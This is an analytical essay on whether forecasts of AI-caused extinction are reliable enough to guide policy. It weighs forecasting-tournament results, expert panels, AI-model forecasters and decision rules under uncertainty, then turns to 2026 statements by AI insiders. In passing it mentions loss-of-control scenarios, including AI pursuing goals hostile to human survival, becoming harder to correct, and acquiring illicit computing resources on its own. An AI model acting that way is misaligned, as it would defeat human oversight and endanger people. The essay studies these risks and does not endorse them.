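Under both the Brier and logarithmic scores, a forecaster who is unsure of the true probability *q* gets the best expected score by announcing the mean of its possible values, weighted by how plausible the forecaster finds each one. This is because, for any announced *p*, the expected score is a linear function of *q*, so replacing *q* with its mean gives the same result.

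Suppose a forecaster's belief is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in a million to 1%, so that each tenfold step is equally likely. The median is 0.01%. The mean is (0.01 − 0.000001)/ln(10,000), or about 0.11%, which is eleven times the median but only a ninth of the top of the range. Compared with announcing the mean, announcing 1% would add 0.0065 to the expected logarithmic penalty, and announcing the median would add only 0.0016. Under the Brier score, the added penalty is about 80 times as large for 1% as for the median. A forecaster who followed Narayanan and Kapoor's advice would usually do worse than one who announced too low a probability.

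They concede most of this in a footnote, saying that the incentive is to report the mean, though the median might be closer to what people ordinarily mean by a belief. But the mean is the right number for an official adding up expected deaths. With eight billion people alive, the mean gives 8.7 million expected deaths and the median gives 800,000. The median leaves out most of the danger, which comes from the possibility that the risk is close to 1%.

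The mean's sensitivity to the top of the range also helps their case. If the forecaster raises the top from 1% to 10%, the mean rises about eightfold, to 0.87%, while the median only triples. The reported mean then depends mostly on a guess about the worst plausible case, the part of the range with the least evidence.

Neither rule can have inflated the best-known estimates, because the 2022 tournament's organisers didn't pay participants for their own probabilities of extinction.

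### The first 38 results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published in September 2025, summarises how participants did on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The 38 questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons.

Experts working in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Members of the public did far worse, at about the level of the bottom 3% of participants.

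Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual result on four measures. MATH is a set of competition math problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and QuALITY is a test of reading long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
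| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results weren't independent, because language models improved faster than people expected and that raised all four. If they had been independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by about 65 to one, the ratio between the products of the two columns. The evidence is probably closer to that of a single question, where the experts' probability was two to four times as high as the superforecasters'.

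The experts' advantage on AI also looks less impressive beside the climate results. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did in both subjects, but were more accurate only on AI. They may have understood AI better, or specialists may tend to be optimistic about their own technology.

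These results are weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that AI researchers' enthusiasm for their field inflates their estimates. If enthusiasm had badly distorted their forecasts, the experts would probably have overestimated AI progress by 2025, but they underestimated it. They could still have overestimated the danger of AI, which is a separate judgement.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, the situation Sempere describes. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, and there was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but not the trend rule. Combining forecasts helped because individual errors partly cancel, although Narayanan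 and Kapoor had doubted it would. But it couldn't remove an error that nearly everyone shared, such as expecting AI to improve more slowly than it did.

### Accuracy and views on extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range estimates to believe. It compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Selecting the most accurate participants would therefore not have helped an official choose between the estimates of 3% and 0.38%.

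Hickman argues for trusting people according to how well they predict AI progress. The argument holds up for forecasts of capabilities. Superforecasters gave less than a 10% chance, on average, to what AI achieved, which is a good reason to discount their expectations about capabilities. The experts' 25% was also low. But in this sample, accuracy about AI progress wasn't associated with any particular view of extinction, which limits how far Hickman's argument applies to extinction estimates.

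It was a weak test, though, because only some of the 38 questions were about AI, and a score based on so few questions depends heavily on luck, which pulls any correlation towards zero. If every event in a 38-question tournament had a true chance of 50%, a forecaster who said 50% each time would have only about a 70% chance of beating a rival who was always ten percentage points off. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) models larger tournaments and finds that even 100 questions are too few to reveal differences in long-run accuracy. The superforecasters' original reputation is more secure, because they stayed accurate across hundreds of questions and more than one year.

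Little now supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for the superforecasters' numbers over the experts', since the two groups tied overall and the experts did better on AI. These results don't justify adopting the experts' 3% instead, because accuracy had no visible connection with views about extinction.

The estimate an official gets also depends on which superforecasters they ask. Sempere says the members of his team, Samotsvety, expect much larger changes from AI than the superforecasters the Institute chose for its tournament. Scott Alexander used Samotsvety as an example of good forecasters. Both groups have good records on ordinary questions, so those records can't show which group is right about AI.

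More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one, so the superforecasters would need many such results to offset one miss.

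### A panel that keeps answering

The Forecasting Research Institute now has a more regular source of evidence, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year series of surveys of leading AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The Institute had to revise the launch report after critics found a mistake in how it presented one question, which was framed as a prediction about other people's judgements.

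Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scores forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own as a LEAP panellist. He had predicted that AI would get 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was more than most panellists expected, but AI had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would together have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

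Most forecasters, however, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment yet. A survey by AI Digest, summarised in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, found that combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on public attention to AI. Someone who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology could point out that the worst misses were mostly about what AI can do in tests, not its effects on the wider economy, though the underestimate of revenue growth fits that account less well.

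Superforecasters have responded to their mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the panel's mid-2025 forecasts of AI's importance by 2040 with its forecasts from April and May 2026. Both used a ten-point scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice the experts' increase from 7.86 to 8.06.

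On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. They expected AI to reach 80% success by 2028 on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, while the experts' median was 2030. Both groups expected that at the end of 2026 the longest such task would be one that takes a person about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that could do tasks of three hours and six minutes.

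The superforecasters' low estimates of catastrophe in 2022 may have come from expecting slow progress. The next LEAP survey, from May and June 2026, helps to test this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause the death of more than 10% of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 if progress up to 2030 was slow, and a 10% chance if it was rapid.

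Forecasters in the 2022 tournament estimated the probability of almost the same event. The AI experts' median was 12%, between five and six times the superforecasters' 2.13%. Differences over the speed of AI could account for most of that gap only if nearly all the superforecasters had been picturing the slow world and nearly all the experts the rapid one, which is hard to believe. When the Institute later brought sceptics and concerned people together, both groups gave about a 90% chance of very powerful AI by 2100, although they may have disagreed about how soon it would come. Speed probably explains some of the disagreement. The rest must be about what happens once such AI exists, and forecasters have no record on that yet.

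LEAP also gives Narayanan and Kapoor some new support. Without assuming any particular pace of AI progress, the panel's experts gave a 2% chance of such a catastrophe by 2050 and 5% by 2100, whereas the tournament's experts had given 5% and 12%. AI advanced faster than expected in those four years, and the experts say that fast progress raises the risk, so the estimates should have gone up. They are most likely lower because the Institute asked different people, since many of the tournament's experts had links to effective altruism. This fits fairly well with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that such figures mostly reflect how much different samples of people worry about AI.

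One question in LEAP might build a more relevant record. Experts gave a 62% chance, and superforecasters 70%, that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Both groups thought that if such an event happened, there was an even chance it would happen by 2035. Events like this are closer to a catastrophe than benchmark scores are, and they may be common enough for researchers to compare forecasts with results. But forecasters mostly expected them to come from faults in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, so a good record on this question might still reveal little about the risk of losing control of AI.

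### Asking AI models instead

Language models are now good forecasters too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard that shows the median of four leading models' forecasts of catastrophes. On 10 September 2026, the median probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The figures for 2050 and 2100 are two to three times those of LEAP's experts.

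One reason the Institute gives for trusting the models is that one of them matched superforecasters in July 2026 on the Institute's benchmark of ordinary forecasting questions. This infers skill at forecasting catastrophes from skill on ordinary questions, an inference Narayanan and Kapoor rejected for human forecasters. The models also disagreed, with forecasts for 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%, so an official would still have to decide which model to believe.

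Alexander, who defended probabilities for one-off events in 2024, now treats it as an open problem whether success on ordinary questions carries over to unusual ones. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), he writes that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and that researchers need to learn how this success "decays" on other kinds. To compare policies, a government needs conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if some other event happened first. When the Institute tested such forecasts about a year earlier, the models did significantly worse.

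Alexander calls AI progress a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work in other fields seem to fail there, though some experts doubt that there is anything to explain. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open mathematical questions, during the year. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September. If forecasters can be that much less skilled at predicting the next year of AI than at predicting elections, it is hard to assume that their skill extends to extinction, a much more distant question.

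*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six months to two years away, with separate records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably welcome these tournaments, since they support milestone forecasts. But the paper describes extending such records to long-range questions as an unsolved problem.

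The Institute is testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, counting how often each outcome follows. Alexander describes this as a way to test forecasts about cause and effect. In principle, it could also supply the thousands of rare disasters needed to test forecasts of very small probabilities. But a forecaster who did well would have shown skill with rare disasters in a game with written rules, and researchers would still have to find out how much of that skill carries over to the real world.

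## Whether there is one right number, and how to act without it

A good forecasting record can't show whether 3% or 0.38% is closer to the true risk of extinction from AI by 2100. There may be a right answer that nobody knows how to recognise, or today's evidence may not single out any number, in which case careful people could keep disagreeing for a very long time. Governments have to choose policies either way. Philosophers and researchers who study decision-making have written a good deal that is relevant to this problem, though most of them weren't responding to Narayanan and Kapoor.

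### Confidence as well as probability

Narayanan and Kapoor refer readers to Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (2018), which distinguishes how likely a claim is from how sound a basis an analyst has for judging its likelihood. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor tells a patient that she almost certainly doesn't have a rare disease. The doctor may have run many tests, or may know only that hardly anyone has the disease. The probability could be equally low in both cases, but only a doctor who has run the tests can defend it with evidence about this patient.

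They divide confidence into three parts:

- reliability of the available evidence, or how far the estimate depends on facts about the case instead of the analyst's starting assumptions
- range of reasonable opinion, or how widely plausible estimates differ
- responsiveness to new information, or how far further study might change the estimate

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the paper because two forecasts with the same probability can have very different policy implications. They think the evidence behind estimates of extinction from AI is weak and that opinions on the risk vary widely.

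They don't discuss how much the estimates respond to new evidence, but this matters to an official deciding whether to wait. Waiting is most useful when people expect to learn a lot soon. Resolving even the Forecasting Research Institute's best short-term cruxes was expected to bring sceptics and concerned participants only slightly closer together. A stable estimate often reflects good evidence, but here it may only mean that little decisive evidence is coming, which weakens the case for postponing a decision until the numbers improve.

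Friedman and Zeckhauser also acknowledge that the strength of the evidence doesn't directly affect expected utility. A 1% chance based on guesswork counts as much in the calculation as one based on a century of records. Evidence matters to them for an ethical reason, because many people think public policy shouldn't cause harm without concrete justification. Similarly, a jury shouldn't convict someone who merely seems very likely to be guilty.

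Their two main cases come from George W. Bush's presidency. The administration justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq partly by the danger that Saddam Hussein would obtain nuclear weapons. Analysts had inferred this from circumstantial evidence and Saddam's past behaviour, and their published reports didn't make clear how much the inference relied on prior beliefs. In 2007, the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told Bush that a building at al-Kibar in Syria was surely part of a weapons programme, but that he had low confidence in that judgement because the agency couldn't find the programme's other parts. Bush decided not to attack it.

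Both cases support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a high probability may not be enough to justify drastic action. But bombing a country is much more drastic than most proposals for regulating AI, so it's reasonable to demand better evidence for bombing.

Friedman also does not think officials should do without numbers. In *War and Chance* (2019), he argues that foreign policy officials often avoid assessing uncertainty and make worse decisions as a result. He rejects the common belief that such assessments are too subjective to be useful. When Friedman and Zeckhauser surveyed national security professionals, each of the three kinds of confidence separately affected how respondents judged high-stakes decisions, which is some evidence that officials can handle the extra detail. A table of extinction estimates could therefore include a note on the evidence behind each one, and officials might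 well pay attention to it.

### Why careful people might never agree

*Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, a 2026 LessWrong post, is more pessimistic about future evidence than Narayanan and Kapoor are. It argues that even a perfect Bayesian with unlimited computing power couldn't get from the present evidence to a single probability.

The author calls a probability "canonical" if all reasonable scientific approaches lead to roughly the same value. The chance that a huge asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical, because astronomers' routine observations bear directly on it and would bring people's estimates together wherever they started. For AI, suppose one theory is that advanced systems will end up pursuing goals that conflict with human survival, and another is that institutions will keep them under control. So far AI has improved and nobody has lost control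 of the world to it, which fits both theories. Another year like that is about equally probable on either theory, so the likelihood ratio is close to one and Bayes' rule barely changes anyone's odds.

The starting odds then determine the answer. People often set them by giving simpler theories more weight, but how simple a theory looks depends on the concepts used to state it, much as the length of a program depends on the programming language. In the mathematics the author uses, each extra bit in a theory's description halves its weight.

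A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the alarming theory implies a 50% chance of extinction and the reassuring one implies 0.1%. If the alarming theory is ten bits shorter than the reassuring one in one person's language, that person favours it by 1,024 to one and puts the overall risk at about 50%. If it is ten bits longer in another person's language, that person puts the risk at about 0.15%. To reach even odds between the theories, the second person would need evidence about a thousand times more probable on the alarming theory than on the reassuring one. The difficulty of translating between the two languages limits the gap, but that limit can be very high.

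Evidence can also push people in opposite directions. The author imagines a company releasing a model that finds many security flaws. Someone who fears loss of control might become more worried, while someone who trusts institutions might expect defenders to use the model to fix the flaws. Their disagreement could then fluctuate for decades without shrinking overall.

One commenter objected with the example of a planet that no meteor has ever hit. Its inhabitants see an object the size of the Moon heading for them. They have no past cases, but they know enough physics to predict what will happen. The commenter thought an ideal reasoner could likewise settle the argument about AI, because the everyday world contains more than enough information about algorithms, politics and economics. After all, people on both sides appeal to such facts.

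The author agreed about the meteor because the inhabitants know the mechanism, whereas people who argue about AI disagree about the mechanism. More data won't help unless it is more probable under some of the rival theories than under others.

That is right, but it doesn't show that the theories will keep making the same predictions. Whether they do is an empirical question. The early results of the 2022 tournament fit the author's view fairly well, since accuracy on short-range questions had no visible connection to beliefs about extinction. But the two theories could easily make different predictions about whether AI systems become harder to correct as they grow more capable, and researchers may yet find out. Narayanan and Kapoor's more modest claim that the evidence is currently poor is easier to defend.

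The author's other argument is about definitions. If an existential catastrophe means a permanent loss of humanity's potential, nobody can confirm one by watching for a limited time, since people might recover later. Any procedure that sorts simulated futures into "doom" and "not doom" within a finite time will therefore misclassify some of them, and people will disagree about which procedure to use. This is a real problem for estimates of existential catastrophe, but not for the tournament's question about extinction, because survivors in 2100 could check whether AI had reduced the population to below 5,000.

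The author proposes that rival camps agree on warning signs, and on what each sign would mean, before anyone looks for them. One suggested sign is an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources by itself. The proposal resembles the Institute's search for cruxes. Even the best cruxes had a small effect, which suggests that the proposal will be hard to carry out.

### Ordinary reasons for wide disagreement

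The LessWrong argument is about perfect reasoners. Real forecasters have more reasons to differ, and titotal lists eight: made-up inputs, data that don't reach far enough, the lack of any natural lower limit, anchoring, misplaced humility, errors that multiply, other biases, and groupthink. In one survey titotal cites, AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from one in 100 billion to one in ten.

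Some of the spread may come from how the question is phrased. People mostly use percentages for events with at least a 1% chance, and titotal suggests that asking for a percentage may push answers above that level. Asking for odds of "one in X" may push them far below it.

Groupthink can produce agreement that is just as unreliable. If a prominent thinker guesses 5% for some new danger and others copy the figure out of respect, 5% soon becomes the moderate position. titotal points out that if the thinker had said 0.1%, that might have become the moderate position instead.

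titotal concludes that existential risk estimates are more likely to confuse people than to help them. That seems too strong for every use of the numbers. An official who needs to know whether a risk is above or below some threshold can tolerate a large error, provided that the estimates are all on the same side of it.

### When a number is worth using

theviolethour's blog post *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* offers a useful test. A poker player does well to calculate the probability that an opponent has a certain hand. But suppose the player doesn't know the rules, what is in the deck or even what a card game is. It would be silly for that player to assign probabilities and make whichever bet had the highest expected value before asking how the game works.

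It isn't clear how the player could follow advice to imitate an ideal Bayesian. An ideal Bayesian considers every possible hypothesis, which a person could never finish doing. Copying only part of the ideal can make someone's reasoning worse.

theviolethour describes three kinds of evidence that would justify relying on long-range forecasts:

- Forecasters are well calibrated on near-term questions.
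- Researchers understand which habits of thought make them well calibrated, and why those habits track near-term events.
- The forces behind distant events resemble the forces behind near-term ones.

Superforecasters meet the first condition for many subjects, though they have done poorly on AI progress. Nobody has shown that the third condition holds for extinction. Some people may forecast elections and technology well because those subjects have regular patterns, and losing control of a superintelligent AI might follow none of those patterns.

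The usual reply is that governments have to weigh likelihoods anyway, so they may as well write the numbers down and check them. theviolethour accepts this only for someone who already has a roughly accurate picture of the possibilities. But a government may have to act before anyone has such a picture.

Researchers can still explain more of the rules without estimating p(doom). In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) break possible routes to extinction into steps and ask which safeguards would have to fail at each. They decline to estimate a probability and insist that evidence for one step isn't evidence for a whole route. Someone who shows that AI could cause a war or a financial collapse, for example, still has to explain why no group of people would survive. This work can help a government choose which safeguards to strengthen, but not how much to spend on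 them.

### How precise the number has to be

To decide on spending, an official can start from the policy and work out how high the risk would have to be for it to be worthwhile. Let *C* be the policy's cost, *r* the fraction by which it cuts the risk, and *L* the value of what extinction would destroy. The policy breaks even when the risk is

*p* = *C*/(*rL*)

Suppose a policy costs $50 billion and cuts the risk by a tenth, and an official values the loss at $1,000 trillion. A tenth of that loss is $100 trillion, so the policy breaks even if the risk is 0.05% ($50 billion divided by $100 trillion). The superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% are both above this, so the official doesn't have to choose between them. At 0.38% the policy is worth $380 billion, and at 3% it is worth $3 trillion. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million would value it at only $100 million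 and should oppose it.

All these inputs are invented, so it's worth changing them.

| Cost | Cut in the risk | Value of the loss | Break-even risk | Worthwhile at one in a million? | At 0.38%? | At 3%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 10% | $1,000 trillion | 0.05% | No | Yes | Yes |
| $50 billion | 1% | $1,000 trillion | 0.5% | No | No | Yes |
| $5 trillion | 10% | $1,000 trillion | 5% | No | No | No |
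| $50 million | 10% | $1,000 trillion | 0.00005% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $50 billion | 10% | $80,000 trillion | 0.0006% | No | Yes | Yes |

The $1,000 trillion is $125,000 for each person alive, which is low by the standards of rich countries. The last row uses $10 million a person. Neither figure includes future generations. The philosopher Richard Chappell's essay *X-risk agnosticism* cites an argument by Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman that reducing existential risk passes a cost-benefit test even if analysts count only the interests of people already alive.

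Discounting works in the other direction. If extinction would happen 50 years from now and the government discounts future losses by 3% a year, the original 0.05% rises to about 0.22%. The superforecasters' median is still above it, but not by much.

The experts and superforecasters disagree about a policy only when its break-even risk lies between their median estimates, as in the second row. A government can often avoid that dispute, but not so easily the one with someone who puts the risk at one in a million. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the usual estimates could be thousands of times too high, then even when both medians are above the break-even risk, that is poor evidence that the policy is worthwhile.

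The policy's effect is just as uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI development would probably make extinction more likely. Suppose an official gives the $50 billion policy a 60% chance of cutting the risk by a tenth and a 40% chance of raising it by a tenth. The expected cut is then 2%, and the break-even risk rises from 0.05% to 0.25%. If the official thinks the two effects are equally likely, no level of risk would justify the policy. Officials may therefore gain more from studying what a policy would do than from another survey of p(doom).

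### Ranges in place of single numbers

An official who doesn't trust any one estimate could use an imprecise probability, which is a range or set of probabilities. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* uses an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized toothpaste. It's hard to see why anyone should put the chance that the next object is toothpaste at 38% instead of 52%. Many philosophers think a range, such as 10% to 80%, would be more reasonable.

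Probability ranges have a fairly clear meaning. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, explain that someone who gives a range of 25% to 50% thinks the event is at least as likely as getting two heads in a row with a fair coin, and no more likely than getting heads on a single toss. They also recommend that analysts say whether the knowledge behind an estimate is strong, moderate or weak, much as Friedman and Zeckhauser would.

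But an official with a range of probabilities still needs a rule for choosing. One rule, called maximality, rejects an option only if some other option does better at every probability in the range. If the range for extinction is 0.38% to 3%, the original $50 billion policy does better than doing nothing at every probability, so the official should adopt it. If the range goes down to one in a million, doing nothing is better at the low end and the policy is better at the high end, so maximality permits either.

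Maximality may seem to waste information if most of the range favours the policy. A commenter on *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* accepts that maximality would be a bad rule if a set of probabilities contained useful information beyond what holds for every probability in it, but doubts that it does. For AI the doubt seems reasonable, because nobody has a good way to decide how much of the range should count.

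Under maximin, a more cautious rule, the official compares the worst expected result of each option and chooses the least bad. With a range from one in a million to 3%, the worst case is 3% for both options. At 3%, the expected loss is $30 trillion with no action and $27.05 trillion with the policy, including its cost. Maximin therefore favours the policy however low the bottom of the range is, so whoever sets the top effectively makes the decision.

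Narayanan and Kapoor would dislike that, but they could use the same rule against the policy. If the official also allows that the policy might raise the risk by a tenth, the policy's worst expected loss becomes $33.05 trillion, and that one added assumption is enough to make maximin favour doing nothing instead.

Elga himself thinks people should have precise probabilities, because ranges can lead them to turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose someone offers a bet that pays $15 if the next object is toothpaste and costs $10 if it isn't, and then a second bet with the outcomes reversed. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain. But a person who puts the probability of toothpaste at 10% to 80% could refuse each bet when it was offered, since each loses money on average at one end of the range.

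A government could make a similar mistake if it judged each AI policy separately. Some policies are worthwhile mainly if AI turns out to be dangerous, and others mainly if it doesn't. A government that rejected each because it might be useless could miss a combination that would help in either case.

### Precaution and a 1% chance

Chappell thinks people can reach a practical conclusion while remaining very unsure of the probability. In *X-risk agnosticism*, he gives some weight to each of several ways of estimating existential risk from all causes this century. Humanity's survival so far suggests a low risk, while the disappearance of other human species after a more intelligent competitor arrived suggests a higher one. He puts the total at about 1% and considers anything from roughly 0.1% to 5% reasonable, though he admits these numbers are made up.

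People who live near a nuclear power station want it to have safety engineers even if the chance of disaster in their lifetime is below one in a thousand. Chappell argues that much larger catastrophes also call for precautions, unless someone can confidently put the risk below about one in a million. He doesn't think society should spend nearly everything it has on these precautions, but he thinks spending nothing would be reckless.

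A version of the argument about AI alone uses an apparently weaker premise. If there is even a 1% chance that within a decade companies will build AI that people can't be confident of surviving, then governments should investigate urgently and take precautions. This 1% is the probability that such an AI will be built, though it is easy to mistake for the probability of extinction. Someone who accepts the 1% and thinks such an AI would have a 10% chance of killing everyone puts the risk of extinction at 0.1%, which is enough to justify the $50 billion policy. If they think the AI would have only a 1% chance of killing everyone, the risk is 0.01%, which is too low to justify that policy. Either figure could still justify a cheap research programme.

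Critics can also accept the 1% and object to the cost, since even a large possible loss doesn't justify paying for a precaution that doesn't work. AI companies, universities and some governments already work on safety, so additional money might achieve little. And if nobody knows what kind of system would be dangerous, officials may not know what to regulate.

Another philosopher, David Thorstad, objects to the way people arrive at the 1%. In Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), he says that longtermists, who think that influencing the far future is a leading moral priority, often answer doubts about a bold claim by saying that it needs only a small probability, such as 1%, to outweigh everything else. Thorstad replies that without good reasons to believe a bold claim, its probability may be far below 1%. There are countless incompatible stories about the future, and their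 probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, so most of them must be extremely unlikely. His example of such a story is a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever.

He compares the reasoning to Pascal's wager. If a small chance of an infinite reward is a reason to believe in God, then a small chance of a different god who punishes believers is a reason not to. Naming more gods won't settle the matter, so people have to argue about which are more likely. The comparison works well against anyone who defends a restriction on AI merely because it might prevent extinction. The restriction might also cause extinction, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, so its defender has to explain why it is more likely to prevent extinction than to cause it.

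Chappell replied in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had meant that showing a claim to be "inconclusive" or probably false doesn't make it safe to ignore. He also denied that Thorstad's starting assumptions should be the default. Another commenter pointed out that nobody argues for the future with the carols, whereas people have argued at length that existential risk is high now.

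Chappell is right that it isn't enough for a sceptic to show that extinction from AI is unlikely. But stating a probability of 1% doesn't justify it, and an official who uses his figure is relying on the sort of estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

The 2024 argument's comparison with Pascal's wager fits some uses of these estimates much better than others. Unlike Pascal's infinite reward, the $50 billion policy has a finite benefit, and it is no longer worthwhile at a probability of one in a million. The comparison is much closer when people count enormous future populations. Thorstad quotes the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who gives a 0.01% chance to a future with 10⁵² happy people. On that assumption, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ would save 10²⁸ lives on average, enough to outweigh any ordinary policy.

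One way to avoid such conclusions is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Thorstad mentions thresholds of about one in 100,000 from the Marquis de Condorcet, one in a million from the mathematician Émile Borel, and 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ from a recent paper by Bradley Monton. Here the threshold would apply to the chance that the policy prevents extinction. If the risk is 0.38% and the policy cuts it by a tenth, that chance is about one in 2,600, well above all three thresholds. If the risk is one in a million, the same cut gives a chance of one in ten million, which Condorcet and Borel would ignore. So officials who accept the tournament's medians can't dismiss the policy as a case of Pascal's wager, but they still need some reason to trust the medians.

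### What people could reasonably reject

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a state shouldn't limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who fears AI could reply that people shouldn't have to accept a risk of extinction because of such beliefs either. If AI companies create that risk, they impose it on everyone, including people who never agreed to it. The belief that the risk is negligible is also controversial, and reasonable people can reject it.

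Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a government that leaves companies alone isn't forcing anyone to do anything, so it has less to justify. This is partly right, but governments routinely restrict people who endanger others. If a factory owner wanted to store explosives beside a school, parents could reasonably object to a council that refused to act until every expert agreed about the danger.

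Governments don't always place the burden of proof on those who want a restriction. A company has to show a regulator that a new drug is safe enough before selling it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that drug trials measure side effects directly and a good drug can pass them. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a future AI will stay under control, so requiring proof of safety could amount to a ban. This is a strong objection to requiring proof, but not to requiring developers to run existing tests and show outsiders the results.

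People could also reasonably object to delay. According to the LessWrong post, the philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building superintelligent AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone alive today will die if nothing changes, and advanced AI might prevent that, so Bostrom thinks even a high chance of catastrophe could be worth accepting. He doesn't claim to know the chance, and works out the best choice for probabilities from 1% to 99%. Someone who is seriously ill might agree with him when a healthy parent of young children might not.

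If every policy had to depend only on beliefs that no reasonable person could reject, restricting AI and leaving it alone might both be ruled out. A government would do better to compare how serious people's objections are. An AI company can object that a safety rule loses it time and money and makes its customers wait, while other people can object that having no rule leaves them with a higher chance of being killed. How much weight the second objection deserves depends on the probability that Narayanan and Kapoor hoped to leave out. If that probability is 0.38%, a rule that cuts the risk by a tenth lowers a person's chance of dying this way by about one in 2,600, and most people would probably think that worth a few months' delay to a new product. If it is one in a million, the same rule lowers the chance by one in ten million, and the company would have the better case.

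## What laws, companies and officials do with the numbers, to December 2026

People can use an extinction probability to warn the public, to decide which dangers a government should deal with first, or to set a threshold in a law or a company's safety rules. A warning can still be useful if the number is three times too high, but a threshold needs a much more precise number, because companies have to know whether they have crossed it. In 2026 senior people in AI quoted such probabilities to very large audiences, but the main state laws and the European code for AI developers make little or no use of them.

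### A warning from inside Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote on X that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. He gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed with him and gave a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. This explains his concern but not how he arrived at his estimate. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reported that Hubinger considered current risks low.

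Journalists compared Hubinger's figure with those of other well-known people. The figures below come from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), except Geoffrey Hinton's September remark, which comes from Constantin's *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (2026).

| Person | Estimate | Event | Time span reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | A decade |
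| Geoffrey Hinton, September 2026 | 10% is "not unreasonable" | AI wipes out humanity | A decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, earlier | 10% to 20% | AI causes human extinction | None |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | AI catastrophe | None |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |

Only the first two rows describe the same event over the same period. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, may have been counting disasters that most people would survive.

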